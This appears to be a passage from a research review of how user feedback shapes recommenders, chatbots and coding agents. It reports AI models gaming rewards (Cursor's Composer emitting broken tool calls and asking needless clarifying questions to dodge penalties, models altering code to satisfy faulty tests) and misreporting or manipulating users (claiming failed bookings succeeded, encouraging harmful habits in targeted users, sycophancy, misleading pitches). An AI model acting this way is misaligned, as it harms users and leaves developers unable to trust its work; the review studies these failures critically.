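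The X experiment measured opinions, which differ from tastes in content. A person may come to distrust a politician without wanting more posts about him. The change in whom people followed is closer to a change in taste, but it could also reflect which accounts they had learned about. Because the experiment compared whole feeds, it can't separate the effect of predicting engagement from the effects of X's other rules for promoting or demoting posts.

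It does offer a little evidence about a changing mix of users. Of the people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This would change the mix of users in the logs if the algorithm retained some kinds of user better than others.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to describe users, generate extra training examples or choose items directly. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), first titled *Echoes in the Loop*, tested one system of each kind on records of films, books and local businesses, simulating five rounds of recommendation and retraining. In the main setting, users accepted every recommendation regardless of taste, which makes it a stress test of biased logs.

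The language models introduced errors that a conventional click model cannot make. When GPT-4o wrote profiles of film viewers from their viewing histories, it got the occupation wrong for 93% of them. It labeled many of them film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. The system that directly recommended items invented 4% of its films, 7% of its books and 13% of its businesses. Later rounds didn't correct the false profiles, and recommendations generally became more concentrated on popular items.

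Park and colleagues also found that, for 86–92% of users, the recommending model gave the most attention to an item in the user's history that the system had itself recommended earlier. They interpret this as growing reliance on its own output. But every new item in the history was a recommendation in this setting, so a model that merely favoured recent items would show the same pattern. When real choices made up half of the new items, the figure fell to 45–65%, about what one would expect from a model with no special preference for its own suggestions.

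By the fifth round, the film recommender found up to 6% fewer of the items that users went on to choose when its new data came only from recommendations, but 24% more when half of that data came from real choices. Behaviour from outside the loop made a large difference, as did the reference data that restrained curation, although weaker biases remained.

Such a recommender doesn't even need retraining to pick up its earlier suggestions, because it reads the user's history as part of its prompt.

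### How much of the change the system causes

After seven weeks in the X experiment, 25.2% of people who were new to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. So nearly four-fifths of the people who held this view on the algorithmic feed would probably have held it anyway. By the same rough calculation, about two-thirds of those who followed a conservative account would have done so without the algorithm.

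These fractions understate the system's share somewhat, because around 15% of participants didn't consistently use their assigned feed. The calculation also attributes the effects of everything before the experiment, including years of recommendations on X and elsewhere, to people's own preferences. No study has randomised people's feeds from the day they joined, and none could easily randomise the effect of a ranking on what other people post.

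With those reservations, existing interests and deliberate choices seem to account for most of what people watch, follow and believe. Ranking clearly affects what they see, and it probably has a small but lasting effect on some opinions. The evidence that it changes their underlying tastes comes almost entirely from simulations built on the assumption that tastes can change in this way.

There is even less evidence that any real recommender began changing its users because doing so improved the metric it was optimized for. X's algorithm increased engagement and changed users' opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that the change in opinions caused any of the extra engagement.

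## Chatbots and coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Several companies have described how they train chatbots and coding assistants on user reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or keeping suggested code. The descriptions are detailed enough to tell whether the companies use a reaction as a reward, to filter the training data, or to choose which model to release.

The practice is older than the current products. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, described training a reward model on signs that users would keep talking. The app then used the model to discard lower-scoring candidate replies before users saw them.

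### A heart emoji as the reward

Users of Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used a million replies from live conversations, a tenth of which had hearts.

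They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the product may give more hearts and return more often.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

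| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. The paper's summary describes the gain of up to 28% as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

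The trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often give one as they leave.

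Users who leave a heart at the end of a chat may be giving thanks for the whole conversation, in which case the word "bye" didn't cause the reaction. The reward model still learned to associate the two, and training then made goodbyes more common. The increase in goodbyes may therefore not be selection for effects. The cheerful tone is a better candidate, since users could respond to it directly, but the live test changed tone and goodbyes together, so their effects can't be separated.

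The goodbyes also weaken the case for using heart reactions as a proxy for user loyalty. Hearts correlated with users returning to the product, but a model trained to earn them ended conversations early. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour may please users briefly but reduce longer-term engagement.

The reward model also gave low scores to refusals, even correct ones, because users seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both trained versions.

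The company can also use the same reward model to help decide which chatbot to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. This would create an outer feedback loop in which past users' reactions help select a model before any new user has seen it. But the correlation might weaken once developers train models to raise the score.

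### Keeping predicted reactions out of the reward

Another team at Meta tried similar signals and decided against using them as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month.

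Each cycle begins with conversations with the current version. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. A reward model trained to predict their choices supplies the main reward for reinforcement learning. The team also trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-downs and whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes. In the end it used only predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-ups, and only to help select data. A chat model writes several candidate replies to a prompt, the scoring models rank them, and the best one becomes a fine-tuning example if its score is high enough.

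Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this caution. Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give one to the final answer instead, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and good night, which is the bias that produced the goodbyes in Meta AI. Reaction rates differ between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation. The model may also credit the latest reply for satisfaction that an earlier reply produced.

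In all four biases, replies are credited with reactions they did not cause. Using the reactions to choose training examples limits how much training can exploit these errors, but it still selects the model for its effects on users. Training a model to imitate the replies ranked highest by a predictor of whether users will keep chatting is also a form of curation, in which the predictor chooses the replies instead of the user.

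Meta also used results from live users to decide how to train its models. It compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in an A/B test and adopted the one that produced 1.5% more of what it calls engagement breadth. In another test, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

Breadth is the average share of periods in the test during which a user engaged with the product. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Each A/B test lasted seven days and usually gave 10% of traffic to each version. Seven of the eight released versions improved both measures, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

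Some of these gains came from new features. Image generation on request added 1.7% to breadth, and a later version that let the model send pictures unprompted, along with other improvements, added another 2.1%. Depth can also change when the mix of users changes. If 100 people use a product for ten minutes each and a new version attracts ten more who use it for two minutes each, depth falls by 7% even though none of the original users spend less time on it.

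### The version that only the reward model liked

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Before a live test, the developers calculate a win rate, which is how often a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's on the same prompt. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers, where the previous version's replies usually scored higher. In the live test, breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

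Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards unusual replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now watch both win rates and treat a large gap between them, or an unusually high value of either, as a sign of overfitting. They aim for about 60% and try to stay below 65%. They followed this rule for versions 13 to 15, and engagement rose again.

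The rule is sensible, but its exact numbers rest on one failure among eight releases. The team also revised its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data at the same time, because version 12 had used far more emojis than earlier models. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 had already used many more of them and still raised depth by 18.2%.

To catch such habits earlier, the team tracks stylistic features of replies, such as length, number of emojis and use of the phrase "I feel like". It compares how often each feature appears in the replies annotators preferred and in those they rejected, then does the same for candidate replies that were and were not added to the fine-tuning data. It also measures these features in the model's own replies after each stage of training. If emojis are much more common in accepted replies than in rejected ones, developers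 know that training may increase their use.

A feature of replies can become more common even when it is hidden from the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, but the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversations in the prompts, because language models copy the style of earlier turns. That is plausible, though replies with emojis may also have had cheerful wording that the reward model could still reward.

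The win-rate rule protects engagement from errors in the reward model. It does not guard against a model that raises engagement in a harmful way, because such a model could have a moderate win rate and do well in the live test. The paper's main response metrics cover problems such as refusals, lecturing and broken instructions, but not flattery or emotional dependence. Replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions. The paper presents this as an improvement, and it probably was in part, since preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. But training for hearts had also made Meta AI more cheerful, while lowering its helpfulness score.

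### How ChatGPT's flattering update won its tests

In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, users' reactions influenced both the reward and the decision to release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it added that the update had combined several changes, including the thumbs-up reward, memory adjustments and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own.

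*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the release in more detail, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it.

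OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured how much users liked and used the product, and flattery can raise both. A larger sample would have made these measurements more precise but would not have revealed the problem. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

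OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after it finished releasing the update, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But that version, from March, was among those that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because of its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Going back one version removes only the effects of the latest round of selection, so a habit that built up over several updates can survive.

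Users' reactions had shaped GPT-4o since before its first release in 2024. According to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, the model learned from users' choices between two replies, a comparison ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and GPT-4o also brought a large rise in daily users. These details come from unnamed people who worked on the model. If their account is right, the training mostly changed how the model talked to people, much as the hearts did at Meta.

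OpenAI has since disclosed a little about how it uses engagement. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplish what they came for, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

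In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal. OpenAI told the newspaper that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from having too much influence. Neither statement includes the weight of any signal, so outsiders can't tell how strongly ChatGPT's training still favors responses that please users.

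Many users disliked the less flattering GPT-5 when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. When the company scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, Fortune (2026) reported. Court cases or regulators may yet reveal more about the training. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

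One of the first remedies OpenAI proposed was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would reduce the reward for pleasing users in the moment, which should reduce simple flattery. But a signal collected weeks later can also reward a reply for how it changed the user in the meantime. In simulations, recommenders changed users' tastes more when they optimised engagement over a longer period, and training a chatbot on long-term satisfaction could create the same incentive. OpenAI has not described the measure in enough detail to show whether it avoids this problem.

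### Learning from the code that programmers keep

Programmers usually need their code to work, so what they do with a suggestion may be more informative than a heart reaction. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on this idea in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it each day, making an average of 273 code completion requests each.

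When the assistant suggests code, Echo records the text just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, Echo extracts whatever code is now between those two passages. A larger language model trims the extract to a piece a person could check in seconds, and further filters remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then trains by ordinary imitation to produce the remaining code.

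If a programmer rejects a suggestion and writes something else, her version becomes the training example. Unlike most user signals, which only indicate whether a reply was good or bad, this supplies a better reply. But when she accepts a suggestion unchanged, the model trains on its own output, and the loop again works by curation, with users selecting which outputs are kept. Dong, Liang and colleagues also warn that the code someone keeps may be a quick workaround instead of a good solution.

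Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the assistant's share of all code rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. The paper calls these measures "un-gamifiable", but a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Suppose it makes 100 suggestions and users accept 26. If it withholds the 30 least promising, two of which users would have accepted, its rate rises to 34% but it contributes less code.

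The developers had to manage this tendency themselves, because too many training examples that teach the model to suggest nothing made it overly quiet. With 50,000 examples, a ratio of one empty example to every ten containing code worked best in offline and live tests. The assistant's share of the code also rose, so making fewer suggestions can't account for the whole improvement. But acceptance rose by 39% in relative terms and the share of code by only 9%, so the acceptance rate probably overstates the benefit.

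The five-month rise is also weaker evidence for a self-improving loop than it looks. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and the gains came while engineers were revising how they extracted, filtered and mixed the data. The engineers used A/B results to set the mix, which added an outer feedback loop to training that is otherwise pure imitation.

### A new model every five hours

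Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a much faster feedback loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates all of the model's parameters, runs tests to catch any serious decline, and deploys the new checkpoint if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so almost all of the training data is on-policy. Older data would make it easier to keep strengthening a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

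In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the method increased the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Response delays also fell by 10.3%, which might explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests it writes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

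Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer solves 30% of tasks of some kind. A genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call is not counted. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability shifts to broken calls, which no update penalises. This mechanism would produce broken calls without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

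Composer's other evasion was to start asking clarifying questions where it would otherwise have made a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Some such questions are useful, but a flaw in the reward meant that asking never became the worse option, however often Composer did it. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

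Meta's models of thumbs-ups had the opposite bias and penalised clarifying questions that users wanted. In both products, a question's value appears only later, in the quality of the final answer, but the training signal assigned that value to the wrong step.

### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that its exploits will be caught sooner. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. They call each attempt to cheat in live training "a bug report", because real users are trying to get something done and will object.

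Cursor's examples only partly support this. Both evasions spread far enough to need a fix, even though real users were involved. A user whose tool call failed may well have been annoyed, but the filter removed her session from training. The company says it found the problem with clarifying questions through its monitoring. Users' objections correct a model only if they affect the reward or reach an engineer, and both evasions exploited gaps in what the reward covered.

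Cheating in simulated training is also less likely to go undetected than the argument implies. Cursor trains its next model mainly on simulated coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), developers noticed during this training that the model was leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the terminal. They can add rewards to correct such behaviour before any customer encounters it.

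The argument works best for faults that users notice quickly. If code doesn't run, users will probably complain or delete it within an hour, which is when Composer usually gets its feedback. If someone finds a security hole a month later, the discovery comes too late to affect the reward, and an edit can persist because nobody has reviewed it. Jackson and colleagues add the condition that the reward must capture what users want, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

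Flattery is even harder to correct, because the users who might object to it are the ones who enjoy it. Users who tried the April update of GPT-4o rewarded the behaviour that OpenAI later withdrew. The complaints that led to the correction came after the general release, mostly from vocal users outside the training process. Controlled experiments can test more directly how models treat users who reward bad advice.

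The speed of a loop also limits what a company can learn before the next update.

| Product | User reaction | Where it affects the model | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI with heart rewards | Hearts | Reward | One to two days for a training run |
| Meta's AI characters | Predicted continuation and thumbs-ups; live engagement | Choice of examples; choice of model and training method | Eight releases in about nine months |
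| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Thumbs, paired preferences, return visits | Reward; choice of model | Five major updates in about a year |
| CodeBuddy with Echo | Code left in the file; acceptance of suggestions | Training examples; mix of data | Repeated revisions over five months |
| Cursor's Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Reward | As often as every five hours |

At Cursor's fastest pace, a seven-day A/B test of the kind Meta uses would span more than 30 checkpoints. The company can still compare the whole updating process with a model that stays fixed, but it can't observe a week's effects of one checkpoint before training the next. Its automatic tests can catch a sudden loss of coding ability between checkpoints. If programmers gradually reviewed the agent's work less carefully, the change would take longer to appear, and by then the company might have trained dozens of checkpoints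 on their approvals.

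## Experiments on what models learn from users' reactions

When a company updates a chatbot, it usually changes many things at once, and outsiders see little of the data. So researchers have reproduced parts of the feedback loop with smaller models, usually using other language models to simulate the users.

### Agreement as a learned response to approval

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human feedback makes it worse. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the mistake, and let r be the reply's reward. Training changes the share of agreeing replies by

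Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(βr), and both quantities refer to the model's replies before training. Here β measures how hard training pushes towards the reward, so it is the inverse of the earlier penalty β. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with exp(βr) as retention. A model that is sure enough of the facts never to agree gives the reward nothing to amplify.

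Whether the reward favours agreement depends on the raters, and it may not do so even if they prefer agreement in most comparisons. A standard reward model sets the difference between two replies' scores equal to the log-odds that raters prefer the first. Suppose one correction in ten explains the mistake unusually well, and raters choose an agreeing reply over such a correction only 1% of the time, but over the other corrections 60% of the time. Raters would choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds would be −0.09, so light training on this reward would make the model slightly less sycophantic.

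Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with the number of replies to choose from on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and fell on the others.

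Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because she probably believes any mistake the prompt contains. Users who give a thumbs-up have usually written the prompt themselves. If they are right, replacing hired raters with users makes a reward favor sycophancy more, even if the users are just as careful as the raters.

Approval does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, from pre-trained to released, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how far a user's suggestion reduced the model's lead for its own answer, separately from the size of that lead, because a confident model can keep its answer even when the suggestion affects it as much as a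 hesitant one. Training on internet text was enough to make every pre-trained model move towards a wrong answer in the prompt, and move further if the prompt attributed that answer to a professor than to someone unreliable.

The tendency to back down when a user objects has a different origin. When the user gave no reason or alternative, the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it was built from, even on questions where the two were equally certain. Some of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so direct training on approval can't be the sole cause, although approval may have influenced which examples their developers used.

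In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated that model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who talked to the model arguing against it. A developer who trained on such ratings would reward the misleading version.

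The participants had no firm belief for the model to affirm, so the experiment did not test sycophancy itself. Later corrections undid the damage, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Training on users' reactions can teach a model to deceive as well as to agree. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on both groups by reinforcement learning, then ran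 the next round with the updated model.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip or event | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A user who takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the dangers |
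| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these settings, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In early experiments, they had trained the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, though slower and less reliable, so training on conversations selected by rating can be enough to teach this behaviour.

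In the advice setting, the model earned its reward by changing what simulated users did. For example, a user asks whether to try online bingo, and the reply affects whether he does. If he plays, he enjoys it in the simulation and tends to rate later replies more highly. This is selection for effects in the strict sense, though the designers built the link between the harmful act and the rating into the simulation.

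To make the therapy setting more realistic, Williams and colleagues mixed a minority of "gameable" users, who reward encouragement of a harmful habit, with users who prefer honest advice. The model received notes about each user, much like those in a chatbot's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice.

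To target users this way, a model must be able to tell them apart. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by three points but lowers everyone else's by three. Compared with giving everyone honest advice, encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. Training therefore favours the targeted behaviour, even though the gain is tiny.

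The model could also use cues unrelated to character. In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage users who liked red and advise those who liked blue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to judge from the user's next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. At those rates, if 2% of users were gameable, about 13 in every 14 harmful conversations would involve people who dislike the advice, and training would probably discourage the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested these weaker cues on an even mix of the two groups, so their result for a population with 2% gameable users comes from notes that describe the user's character.

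When researchers asked a trained model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It might argue, for instance, that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. Written reasoning can misrepresent what goes on inside a model, so these justifications don't show whether the model was pursuing approval or had learned a habit of giving such advice along with an excuse for it.

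Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In the curation model, the same share of reference data limited the writing assistant's flattery to 13%. But those reference examples showed the assistant how to answer the requests in question, while the safety examples came from unrelated conversations and probably did not change what the model had learned about gameable users.

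Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it judged harmful before training on the rest. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false success, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed this even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by generalising from the borderline ones that remained.

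The simulations don't measure how often this would happen in a real product. In them, the booking tool always fails, and risky choices reliably turn out well. Every reply also receives a rating, whereas Meta AI's users seldom gave a heart. Scale could make up for that, since a 2% minority that gave hearts as often as everyone else would have supplied about 2,000 hearts in Meta's training data. But a reward model could use those hearts to target the minority only if something in the conversation identified its members.

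Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on hired evaluators' feedback learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions. This study supports the general mechanism, but hired evaluators are mostly anonymous to the model, so it has little opportunity to learn which ones to target.

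### Competing for a simulated audience

A company may also train a model on whether its messages win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or stories, the model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people.

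One method trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. This is a single round of curation with an ordinary imitation loss. A second method also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. El and Zou then compared the trained and original models on new material and had GPT-4o check both models' messages for misleading content. The table gives the results for the second method.

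| Task | Model | Wins against the original | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the original model advertised a watch case without mentioning its material, and the trained model called it silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. The audience saw only the pitches, so it couldn't check such claims.

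The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. The paper's summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media for Qwen, a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. It also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in its win rate produced 5.7% more misrepresentation. The model with 14% more misrepresentation gained 5.9 points, and its misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27.

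A second audience, which GPT-4o-mini simulated from demographic profiles instead of biographies, produced mixed results. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore carried over to humans, but this result doesn't establish whether the misleading claims caused it. The study also compares the trained models only with the untrained originals, so part of the rise in false claims could come from retraining a model on its own text. Comparing the trained models with one trained on randomly chosen messages would separate that effect from the effect of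 the feedback.

### Feedback that stays in the prompt

A model can also respond to feedback without any training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024), the main example is an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets into its prompt and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking, and distinguish between cases where a model reworks a particular output and cases where it changes its whole approach to the task.

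Suppose the agent's record shows that a mild tweet drew 20 replies and a rude one drew 60. A model trained on a lot of text about social media can infer that a ruder tweet will draw more, and its instructions give it a reason to write one. This is optimisation, because the agent compares outputs by their results and moves towards the ones that did better. But the model's parameters don't change, so if someone deletes the record, the next session starts with mild tweets again.

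The agent also seems to aim at an effect that it was never selected for producing. Its operator gave it the aim, and it learned from pre-training what provokes people. Selection begins only when something persists after the session, such as a shared store of successful tweets or a training set built from the sessions with the most engagement.

Newer models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results while they were writing code and found that even the latest ones often altered their programs to satisfy the wrong tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

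### How far a chatbot can move people

In most of these experiments, users react to a model, but it does not change them in any lasting way. A slower feedback loop could reward a chatbot for influencing users only if the chatbot can change people over weeks and those changes then affect what its developer measures.

Models are persuasive in a single conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that models persuaded people more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The models were also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. Their advantage seems to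 come from how much information they can deliver quickly, since coached experts could match a model restricted to human speed and message length.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a slow feedback loop. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

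The open conversation may have had a larger effect because it was devoted to one policy, which left room for far more information than remarks slipped into chats about other things. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the subject to arise, which may have happened rarely. The open conversation came at the end of the study, so its effect had less time to fade. Openness itself probably didn't help, because *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

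Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from studies have not appeared outside them. Both points concern deliberate political persuasion, but it might be easier for a chatbot to teach someone to want praise than to change her mind about a tax.

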